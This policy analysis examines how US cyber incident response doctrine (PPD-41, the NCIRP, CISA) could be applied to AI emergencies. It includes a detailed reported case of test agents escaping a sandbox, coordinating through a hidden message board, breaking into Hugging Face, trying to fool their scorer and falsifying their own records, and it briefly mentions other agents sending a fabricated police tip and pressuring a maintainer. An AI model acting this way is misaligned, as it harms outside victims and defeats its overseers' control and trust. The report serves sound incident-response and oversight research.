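# National cyber incident response frameworks as templates for AI emergencies

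## How the United States responds to a major cyber incident

A national cyber incident response framework is the set of laws, plans, agencies and specialist teams that a country uses to respond to a serious attack on its computer systems. The main documents in the United States framework are Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41), which President Obama issued in July 2016, and the National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP), which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wrote that December to put the directive into practice. Since 2025, the federal government has begun extending this framework to AI emergencies, meaning events or discoveries involving an AI system that threaten serious harm at national scale and need a response within hours to weeks.

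### From the Morris worm to PPD-41

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. It got in through flaws in common mail and user-lookup software and by guessing passwords. The worm deleted nothing, but it infected the same machines repeatedly until they became too slow to use. The usual rough estimate is that it reached 6,000 of about 60,000 connected computers.

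Programmers at several universities analyzed the worm and wrote fixes within a day or two. Distributing the fixes was harder because many sites had disconnected from the network that the experts would normally have used to reach them. Within hours of the worm's release, a friend of Morris's anonymously posted instructions for stopping it, but the clogged network delayed the message until it was of little use.

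Within weeks, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon agency that had paid for much of the early internet, funded a standing Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University. The team took reports at any hour, worked out what was happening, found people who could repair the flaw and warned everyone else. It owned none of the machines and had no authority to give orders. Governments and companies around the world copied the model, and hundreds of such teams now work under the name CERT or CSIRT (computer security incident response team). Prosecutors handled the case against Morris, and a jury convicted him in 1990 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Different groups therefore handled the repairs and the pursuit of the culprit from the start, and PPD-41 keeps that separation.

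A CERT suits a technical problem that its victims want to solve, but by the mid-2010s some incidents raised questions that no technical team could settle. After the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, the government publicly blamed North Korea, and in 2015 the Office of Personnel Management disclosed that intruders had taken background-check records on more than 21 million people. Investigators, intelligence analysts, network defenders and the White House all had to deal with the same victim at the same time. Congress had already required DHS, in the National Cybersecurity Protection Act of 2014, to write, update and rehearse response plans, but the agencies had no settled division of labour until PPD-41 supplied one. The *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2016), which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) now publishes, justifies the effort by the rising number of incidents,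 a trend it does not expect to reverse soon.

Some of PPD-41's principles apply to any cyber incident. The first federal agency to learn of an incident must quickly notify the other agencies involved in the response. Federal responders protect the details of an incident at a company and generally leave it to the company to inform the public and other firms. More extensive procedures apply only to significant cyber incidents, which are those likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties or public health and safety. Officials use a severity scale from zero to five to help decide whether an incident is significant, and the threshold is level three.

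### The four lines of effort

PPD-41 divides the work into four simultaneous "lines of effort". Suppose intruders have broken into an electricity company's control systems.

Threat response means pursuing the intruders. The Justice Department leads it through the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and a joint task force that the FBI hosts. Agents visit the company, collect evidence, try to establish who is responsible, connect the break-in to others like it and look for ways to disrupt the group behind it.

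Asset response helps the affected company and others that might be next. Responders give the company technical help to fix the vulnerability and limit the damage, then look for other utilities with the same weakness and consider how the region would be affected if the incident spread. In 2016 this was the job of a DHS operations centre. It is now the job of CISA, which was created by a 2018 act and which *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026) describes as the government's lead civilian cybersecurity agency.

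The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support through its Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center. Analysts there combine what agencies know about the attackers, note what is still unknown, and pass the result to the FBI and CISA.

The affected entity, here the electricity company, is responsible for the fourth line. It keeps the power on, deals with customers and regulators, manages its legal exposure and answers the press. When the affected entity is a private firm, the federal government typically stays informed but takes no part. A federal agency that suffers an incident runs its own response, and CISA helps if the agency is civilian.

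The private owner keeps control of the affected systems throughout the response, and federal responders offer help. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024) states that following the plan is voluntary for everyone outside the federal government. This arrangement assumes that the company is a victim, wants the intruder gone, and has roughly the same interests as the government, which is usually true in a cyber incident.

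Three bodies tie the lines together or learn from them afterwards:

- The Unified Coordination Group (UCG) is the temporary body in which the lead agencies, and where needed companies, coordinate their work on one significant cyber incident.
- The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) is CISA's standing group for planning and sharing information with companies.
- The Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) investigated major incidents after the fact, from 2022 until DHS dismissed its members in January 2025.

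The Cyber Response Group, a White House committee above the UCG, settles policy questions and disputes that the agencies cannot settle among themselves. The structure around the group is changing, as the White House announced on 25 November 2026 that it would move its cyber policy and operations teams under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* (2026).

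### A plan from 2016 and an unfinished update

The NCIRP describes itself as a strategic framework, not a tactical or operational plan. It sets out which agency leads on what, and agencies, industries and companies write their own playbooks for the actual procedures. It also covers only the cyber component of an incident. If the intrusion at the electricity company damages equipment or endangers patients in hospitals, the general system for domestic emergencies handles those effects.

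The plan also predates CISA, the JCDC and the CSRB. The 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy called for a new version, and CISA published a draft for public comment in December 2024. The draft keeps the four lines of effort, describes CISA's current role, and adds the JCDC. It divides the work into a detection phase, in which officials confirm an incident and judge its severity, and a response phase, in which they contain it and pursue those responsible. CISA also promised to revise the plan on a regular cycle.

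Comments on the December 2024 draft closed on 14 February 2025, and there is no public record of a final version since then. CISA's web page, *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)*, still offered only the draft in August 2025. In late November 2026, Matthews still relied on the draft to describe the federal response in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, a Newsweek article produced with the help of an AI assistant. Neither source proves that no final version exists, but anyone drafting an AI annex today should assume that the 2016 plan is in force and that the draft is the best guide to how CISA intends to work.

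### CISA's staff and money

Asset response requires staff who can go to a victim and help. CISA had about 3,300 employees in January 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Mullin* (2026), and 2,389 a year later. The number fell further during a DHS shutdown in early 2026, though the acting director, Nick Andersen, gave Congress no new figure. When Congress held a hearing on 19 November 2026, the agency was still nearly 1,000 people below its January 2025 level, which implies a staff of roughly 2,300.

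The administration has since changed course. In its 25 November announcement, the White House said that more than 200 people had been added to critical roles and that it expected more than 400 others in the coming months, with the usual limits on hiring waived. Even if all 400 arrive and nobody leaves, CISA will remain several hundred people smaller than it was. Hiring also takes time. *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the size of that backlog in September. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told lawmakers in June that rebuilding would take about 12 months, perhaps longer, once the Senate had confirmed a director.

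CISA lost more experience than the headcount suggests. Virtually all of its senior officials had left, according to a 2025 internal memo that IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* (2026) cites via Axios. The agency also dismissed probationary employees, including members of its red teams, who simulate attacks to find weaknesses before an enemy does.

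In April 2026 CISA had no full-year appropriation for fiscal 2026 and was operating on temporary funding. MeriTalk's *CISA Budget Request Targets Partnerships, Cuts Nearly 900 Jobs* (2026), which draws on the agency's detailed request, reports that the administration asked Congress to cut 867 positions and $386 million for fiscal 2027. Other reports, including *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* (Clark and Mannix, 2026) and ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns’* (2026), put the cut at about $700 million. Both figures appear with nearly the same number of job cuts, so they probably describe the same proposal with different accounting, but nobody has published a reconciliation. Congress will decide whether to make the cuts. The request would remove 120 of the 145 positions in the division that runs CISA's voluntary partnerships with industry.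 That reduction matters more for AI than its size suggests, because a response to an AI emergency would depend heavily on knowing whom to call at a handful of companies.

It is uncertain how far all this has weakened CISA's ability to respond. In August 2026 five Democratic lawmakers asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to find out, and complained that little was known about the effects. The evidence so far consists of warnings from former officials and critics, and a few episodes. In one, a contractor exposed government credentials on the code-sharing site GitHub, and CISA had to write a playbook during the incident, Constantin (2026) reported in July in *The US agency that defends federal networks did not have its own...*. The episode is more an embarrassment than a measure of CISA's capacity, but it shows that an agency can advise others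 on response for years and still have no procedure ready for an incident of its own.

CISA is also narrowing its purpose. In a strategy of 26 October 2026, summarised in MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*, the agency committed to giving less weight to "all-hazards approaches", which prepare for emergencies of any cause. It will concentrate on removing adversaries from the most important infrastructure, and will begin a review of its core services within 60 days. All-hazards planning would normally cover an unfamiliar kind of emergency, so the change may make CISA less ready for AI incidents that involve no foreign intruder. The strategy gives AI little attention, according to The Vanguard USA's *CISA 2030 strategy drops all-hazards, orders service review* (2026). Yet CISA has been taking on AI duties as it shrinks, and by June 2026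 it was building a classified system for deciding which AI models are powerful enough to warrant government scrutiny.

### "Super intelligence" in official documents

A search of recent federal documents for "artificial intelligence" will miss some relevant ones. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that tells agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in official communications. The order also tells agencies not to acknowledge the older term, according to the wording quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The legal definition is unchanged, as Space.com explained in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, an article on NASA's compliance, so a simple image classifier now counts as super intelligence for federal purposes.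 Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system far more capable than any human.

For someone drafting a plan, this mostly affects vocabulary. But the order also asked officials to develop a possible new federal definition within 60 days, a period that ended in late November 2026, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. A new definition could change which systems a plan covers even if no one amends the plan.

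Responsibility for AI policy has shifted towards the White House. In October Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of coordinating AI policy and of a new Super Intelligence Force. The force has 120 days to recommend a federal approach, including how AI companies report breaches and hacks. Clayton's office already leads intelligence support under PPD-41. The Commerce Department's unit for testing advanced models, formerly CAISI, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing the news site The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House after a White House official complained of poor coordination with Commerce.

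### Four test cases

The term "AI emergency" covers events that have little in common except the technology. Four test cases show the range of these events, differing in who the victim is, who the attacker is and who controls the dangerous system.

When a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service uses a commercial AI model to break into hospitals or power companies, all four lines of effort apply, because the targets are ordinary victims and the attackers are ordinary suspects. The AI developer is an additional party, which may hold records of what the attackers did and can close their accounts.

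In **Case B**, intruders steal a dangerous model by copying its weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The developer is the victim of a break-in, which CISA and the FBI know how to handle. But repairing the developer's network does nothing about the stolen copy, and the people most at risk may never have dealt with the company.

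**Case C: a developer's agents attack outsiders without instruction.** AI agents, systems that take actions through software tools over many steps with little human supervision, break into another organisation's computers although nobody told them to. As in case A, the victim has a damaged network, but there is no intruder to arrest. The developer whose system is carrying out the attack is also the company that can stop it, and it has its own reasons to be careful about what it discloses. Morris's worm, which spread further than its author intended, is a loose early precedent.

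**Case D: a developer finds a dangerous capability before any incident.** A company's tests show, for example, that its new model can find and exploit flaws in widely used software faster than anyone can repair them. Nobody has breached a network or broken a law, so there is no affected entity as PPD-41 defines it, no evidence for the FBI to collect and no system for CISA to restore. The government may still have only days to warn those at risk or ask the company to hold the model back.

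The cases from A to D get steadily further from the event officials designed the NCIRP to handle. A real event can also shift from one case to another, as when a developer flags a model as dangerous (case D) and someone then steals it (case B).

### The request to add AI to existing doctrine

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, includes a short passage on incident response. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a presentation by two officials of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) at a workshop in May 2026, reproduces the passage. Under the plan, because AI systems could fail in critical services or infrastructure, the government should promote the inclusion of AI in "existing incident response doctrine and best-practices" in both public bodies and private firms. NIST is to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries so that standards,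 response frameworks and the technical resources of incident response teams take account of AI. These resources include "fly-away kits", the equipment that responders carry to a victim's site.

Using existing doctrine makes practical sense because the agencies, contacts and legal authorities are already in place. A separate AI organisation would take years to build and would compete with CISA for the same scarce specialists. But the passage is about systems that fail in use, which is a narrower concern than the four cases together. It also rests on the unargued assumption that AI incidents are similar enough to cyber incidents for an addition to the doctrine to suffice.

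Raunak and Cihon asked the workshop whether the existing guidance was sufficient and whether AI incidents were any different. They proposed two categories. The first is attacks on AI systems, and their examples include model theft (case B). The second is harm from the misuse or malfunction of AI. It includes a state using several accounts with an AI provider to run offensive cyber operations (case A), and it could also cover agents that go wrong by themselves (case C). NIST planned to update its cybersecurity guidance for the first category and write separate recommendations for the second, so its staff were already treating part of the problem as needing more than an amendment to cyber practice.

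Case D, in which a developer discovers a dangerous capability and keeps it inside the laboratory, is not an incident under either working definition, even though the government would urgently want to know about it. An attack on an AI system must at least imminently jeopardise that system or its data, and an incident of misuse or malfunction must already have caused harm. The question for the Action Plan's approach is therefore how many of the four cases the existing doctrine can handle, and at which step of a response it fails.

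## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents and who responded to them

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. This was a control incident, an event in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that break their operator's limits. It is a real example of case C. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. A week after the attack ended, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible.

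Most of the dates below come from the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in OpenAI's research systems get onto the internet through a shared internal service |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that the service has been compromised and takes it offline |
| 8 July | Agents get onto the internet again through the rebuilt service |
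| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, source unknown |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes this public |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model that drove the attack |
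| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish separate reports |

### Warnings inside OpenAI

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from the internet and from the company's other systems. The company had switched off some of the models' safeguards to measure the most they could do. The agents could reach one shared service, which supplied software packages. They found and exploited flaws in it to get online. They also used the service to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone.

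Other agents had done both things weeks earlier. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note asking for a file it could not find, and others began leaving notes too. Around 26 May an internal team noticed some of these messages and some of the forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

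Heavy agent traffic then knocked the service out late on 4 July. The next day, responders found signs that an intruder had gained administrator control of the service. They rebuilt it and blocked the routes they knew about. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and within a day agents had found another way out.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the report that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on others. The report acknowledges that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of the message board or its significance, although responders had identified it a week before. The information did not reach the people who could have halted the tests. OpenAI also estimates that the software it now uses to monitor its models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than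 a day before the attack, but that software was not running at the time.

### The attack

On 10 July an agent found login credentials for 14 Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. The next day agents uploaded malicious datasets that made Hugging Face's servers reveal secrets and, later, run the agents' commands. In under 13 hours they went from running commands on one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters, or groups of linked servers. By the end they had run code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and collected credentials for the company's internal network, cloud accounts and messaging system.

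The incident also affected other organisations. The agents used four accounts on four outside services, and Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported that one victim was a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered the public models and datasets its users download. Tampering with them could have spread the damage to many companies.

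An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for collaboration among agents, did most of the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part with its safeguards reduced. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the research model "pre-release", but a week later it said the model was a prototype it had never planned to release. A response plan that covered only models on the market would not have applied to the model chiefly responsible.

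### Why the agents did it

OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. An "agent" here is one run of a model on one task, so the 1,200 were mostly copies of the same few models.

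Many of these agents had impossible tasks. In ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through a particular flaw and bring back a secret string as proof. In some tasks the flaw turned out to be unusable, which the test's designers had not intended. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret strings without breaking into anything. But they expected the automated scorer to read the record of their work and reject any string obtained improperly. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had built no such check.

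The agents therefore looked for ways to fool the scorer or tamper with it. One agent acted as coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and by the afternoon of 11 July it accounted for roughly 60% of the traffic on the board. The agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway.

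Wijk and colleagues infer that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and that stealing answers was secondary. OpenAI had said on 21 July that the models broke in to obtain test solutions. The later explanation is based on more evidence, because the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, while OpenAI made its statement a day after it discovered the link between its agents and the attack. It is still an inference, and the investigators had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

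The transcripts also have a weakness that an ordinary server log does not, because the agents spent a good deal of effort on ways to falsify their own records. About 7% of the transcripts that the investigators assessed contained some successful falsification, all of it small in scale. Anyone investigating a control incident still has to check whether the agents have altered the evidence.

### How two companies identified one attack

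Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses language models to pick out serious signals from routine security data, flagged the break-in. The company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that it had closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected servers and begun replacing its credentials. It concluded from the pattern of activity that an autonomous AI system was behind the attack, but did not know which model was used. It suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted one that anyone could download.

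Hugging Face wanted AI help investigating a log of more than 17,000 events, but safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked the attack code because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to running GLM-5.2, a model with openly available weights, on its own computers, and says it finished in hours work that would usually take days. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted security users. Emergency teams would do better to arrange such access, or install a suitable model, before an emergency.

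On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company knew it was talking to the other party in the incident. The alert on 19 July concerned other agents, which were breaking into OpenAI's own research systems, and nothing yet linked them to Hugging Face. While investigating the alert, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also seen the address of an OpenAI server in its investigation.

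Identifying the attacker required comparing records from both companies. Hugging Face had traces of the attack but could not tell from them who was responsible. OpenAI had the records that identified the source, but it had not noticed the attack. If OpenAI had been slower to investigate or less willing to share what it found, law enforcement might have spent weeks searching for a criminal group.

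### Stopping the agents

The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and OpenAI's responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and took control of an underlying server. These agents had not caused the break-in at Hugging Face, but the interval shows how much agents can do while people investigate an alert.

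In the first hours of 20 July, responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym entirely and cut the test systems' outside connections. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down all work involving the family of research models, and it locked away the models' weights.

On 25 July, OpenAI paused all training and use of the model that had driven the attack and of models derived from it. On 29 July, it shut down another version from the same family, which it had found still running. The company took nine days after the attribution to find all the copies it has reported, even though they were all on its own systems. OpenAI is reviewing work on the models case by case before allowing it to resume.

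OpenAI acknowledges in its report that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incident. The company is writing rules on which behaviour requires escalation, who can order a halt, and when to notify outsiders. It is also building a way to end tests automatically if the person on call does not answer.

### What the federal government is known to have done

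Hugging Face said in its disclosure that it had reported the attack to law enforcement. According to the Reuters account in The Straits Times, *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, Hugging Face called the FBI before OpenAI got in touch. The FBI declined to comment, and Reuters could not establish whether the bureau had opened an investigation. OpenAI told Reuters that the article contained several inaccuracies but did not say what they were. OpenAI's own report later confirmed the article's main point, that the company had learned of its role only about a week after the attack.

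The FBI's task became less clear once OpenAI came forward. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that Hugging Face might withdraw its complaint, since its chief executive, Clement Delangue, had said there was no malicious intent. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also may not apply. Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, explains that criminal liability under the act requires specific intent to access a computer without authorisation, and in many of these cases no human asked for a break-in. Robert Morris's conviction under the same act is a limited precedent because he released his worm on purpose.

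Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told a House hearing in December that people had designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials and supervised the runs, and that the law can hold them to a standard of reasonable care. This is a reasonable reply, but it concerns the developer's negligence, and pursuing that question would make the developer the subject of the inquiry when the responders needed its help.

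Much less is known about the rest of the federal response. Neither Hugging Face's disclosure nor OpenAI's July statement mentions CISA, NIST or a Unified Coordination Group (UCG), so it is unclear from them whether CISA offered help, whether NIST's AI testing centre examined the models, or whether the agencies formed a UCG. The omission does not show that the agencies did nothing, because the companies had no duty to disclose such contacts and, under PPD-41, the FBI should have told the other agencies quickly. But without more information, the incident is not evidence that federal coordination worked or that it failed. OpenAI also had other business with the government while it was investigating the incident. Axios reported on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's public admission, that the company was seeking the government's approval to release its most powerful model.

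Other bodies did issue public notices, which is the usual work of a CERT. ThaiCERT published *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026) on 21 July. Three days later OT-ISAC, a group that shares threat information among operators of industrial systems, published *OpenAI Model Evaluation Leads to Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, gave companies' security chiefs a checklist of steps for the coming week, month and quarter.

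On 31 July, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to OpenAI to ask for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). They were concerned that the company had apparently failed to notice the attack as it happened. The letter's footnotes cite only OpenAI's own statement and press reports, which suggests that the subcommittee had little other information ten days after OpenAI's admission.

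The federal role would be more direct if agents broke into a government network. Former officials and security experts warned in Nextgov's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026) that old systems, contractors and the agencies' own use of AI could all give them a way in. CISA is used to helping civilian agencies, but it would still need the developer to stop the agents.

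### Who saw the evidence

Hugging Face had the records of what happened on its servers. OpenAI had the agents' messages, transcripts and reasoning, the only direct evidence of why they acted. OpenAI shared parts of this evidence with the METR and Redwood team and with the security firm CrowdStrike, which was working with OpenAI's outside lawyers.

That team had three people, who spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July. The review did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the July break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the company's response or its repair plans. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. METR took no payment but used free computing credits that it valued at about $400,000.

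Wijk and colleagues are open about these terms. They state that, except where the report says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, and they praise its willingness to provide more data when asked. They also say that concern about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction. Their findings on the agents' behaviour are detailed and deserve considerable weight. But the main evidence on whether OpenAI acted quickly enough, or told the right people, is OpenAI's own account, which the team did not see before publication and had no mandate to check.

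Delangue asked OpenAI to release the agents' records with sensitive material removed, according to Fortune (2026), and ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported his public call for details that the whole industry could study. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, went further in an article quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, calling for a federal body with the power to compel documents and testimony. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent, and no federal agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate it.

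### Similar incidents at other developers

The Hugging Face attack was one of several incidents. OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in 2026, and Nolan (2026) reported that some employees had known for weeks before the company confirmed it, which it did only after Reuters published the story. Anthropic has also reported agents that escaped sandboxes to cheat on tasks, according to a METR post summarised by The Decoder, and METR has documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across the major AI companies. Arnold and Llerena list Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI as developers whose agents have hacked third parties in separate incidents. By December, when the House Oversight Committee held its hearing on the subject, Johnson had added Google to the list. He also attributes the Hugging Face attack partly to Anthropic's models, but OpenAI's report identifies only its own.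 The incidents differ in seriousness, and most have had far less outside scrutiny than the one at Hugging Face, so a count of them is a poor measure of how often agents cause real harm. They show that a plan for control incidents has to work with several developers, including some that may be slower than OpenAI was in July to say that the agents were theirs.

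## Deciding whether an AI emergency counts as a cyber incident

Someone has to decide whether the plan covers an event before anyone reports it, rates its severity or calls agencies together. For AI emergencies, three official definitions bear on that decision. Two come from cyber policy and law and predate today's AI agents. US agencies published the third in October 2026, after that summer's break-ins.

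### Three definitions

The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive* (2016), known as PPD-41, defines a cyber incident as an event "occurring on or conducted through a computer network" that "actually or imminently jeopardizes ..." of computers, networks, the information on them or the infrastructure they control. Altering a hospital's records harms their integrity, copying them harms their confidentiality, and locking the staff out harms their availability. The directive also says a cyber incident may include a vulnerability that "could be exploited by a threat source", so officials can act before any damage occurs.

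The second definition is in section 3552 of Title 44, part of the law on information security in federal agencies. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2020), an occurrence is an "incident" if it actually or imminently jeopardises information or an information system "without lawful authority", or if it violates, or imminently threatens to violate, "law, security policies, security procedures, or acceptable use policies". The occurrence need not involve a network, and a policy violation can qualify even if it endangers no computer.

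Other laws use this definition, including the one in the U.S. Code's *Title 6 Domestic Security* that governs the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund. The fund pays for help to victims after the Secretary of Homeland Security declares a significant incident, but it cannot be used for an event that falls outside section 3552.

NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA wrote the third definition for their joint guidance of 16 October 2026 on incidents in AI training and evaluation. The National Law Review reported that an "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures ..." to set the scope of the task or keep humans in charge. A near-miss is an event that fell short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The guidance is voluntary, so meeting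 the definition does not in itself create a legal duty. The Vanguard USA reported that the agencies wrote the guidance mainly for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, particularly unreleased ones with reduced safeguards.

The agencies explain the new term by contrasting it with section 3552. A computer system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident, while the AI system is the source of a control incident. Raunak and Cihon had made a similar distinction in May between AI as the "object" and AI as the "subject" of an incident. An event can fit both descriptions. When AI agents break into another company's servers, the agents are the source and the servers are the target.

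A control incident can also have no computer as its target. The agencies' examples include operating physical machinery in unauthorised ways, contacting outsiders and making unauthorised payments. In a real case from July 2026, an Anthropic model sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga. PPD-41 would cover that case only on a strained reading, since the police computers worked as they should.

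### The four test cases under each definition

The table applies each definition's wording to the four cases. No agency has published rulings on events like these, so the harder entries are open to argument.

| Case | Cyber incident (PPD-41) | Incident (44 U.S.C. 3552) | SI control incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: attackers use a commercial AI model against hospitals or power companies | Yes | Yes | No, because the attackers instructed the model |
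| B: intruders steal a dangerous model | Yes, for the theft | Yes, for the theft | No, because people carried out the theft |
| C: a developer's agents attack outsiders without instruction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D: a developer finds a dangerous capability before any incident | Possibly, for software flaws the model has found | Probably not | No, because the model did what its testers asked |

In case A, the break-ins at the hospitals are enough for the emergency to count as a cyber incident. The case would be harder if criminals used the model for something other than hacking, such as planning a biological attack. They would be breaking the developer's acceptable use policy, and section 3552 mentions acceptable use policies. But the law is about protecting information systems, so the term more likely refers to an organisation's rules for using its own computers. A plan that relied on the term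 also covering a developer's policy would be fragile.

The theft in case B clearly harms the confidentiality of the developer's information. When the thieves later run the stolen model on their own machines, they don't endanger anyone else's computers until they attack them, and if they use the model for biology, they may never attack any. The cyber definitions therefore cover the break-in and any later hacking, but the danger may continue for a long time after the break-in without a new incident.

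Case C meets all three definitions. Neither PPD-41 nor section 3552 requires intent to harm, and the agents lacked the system owners' permission. It is less clear whether a failed attempt meets them. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes tests, reported by the UK's AI Security Institute in August 2026, in which agents took unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. Officials could debate whether this "imminently" jeopardised the project's users, but they could call it a control incident or a near-miss without settling that question.

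Case D comes closest to not counting as a cyber incident at all. Only PPD-41's sentence on vulnerabilities might apply. If a model has found unrepaired flaws in widely used software, those flaws could be exploited, so officials may treat them as a cyber incident, though the word "may" means they don't have to. The sentence covers only the flaws, so it gives no basis for acting on the model that found them. It also doesn't cover a model whose dangerous skill is in biology or chemistry.

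### Where cyber doctrine assumes an adversary

A plan can formally cover an event yet offer little help in responding to it. Critics of using cyber doctrine for AI often make this point by arguing that the doctrine assumes an adversary, while an AI system can do harm without an attacker. The claim about AI is sound. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, which can happen without an attack.

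Of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021, 95% involved no attacker, according to *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), a presentation from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that serves US intelligence agencies. However, the sample predates today's agents, and the kinds of failure Brennen lists include discrimination, user error and gradual changes in data. Few such incidents would be national emergencies, so the figure is a poor guide to how many AI emergencies will lack an attacker.

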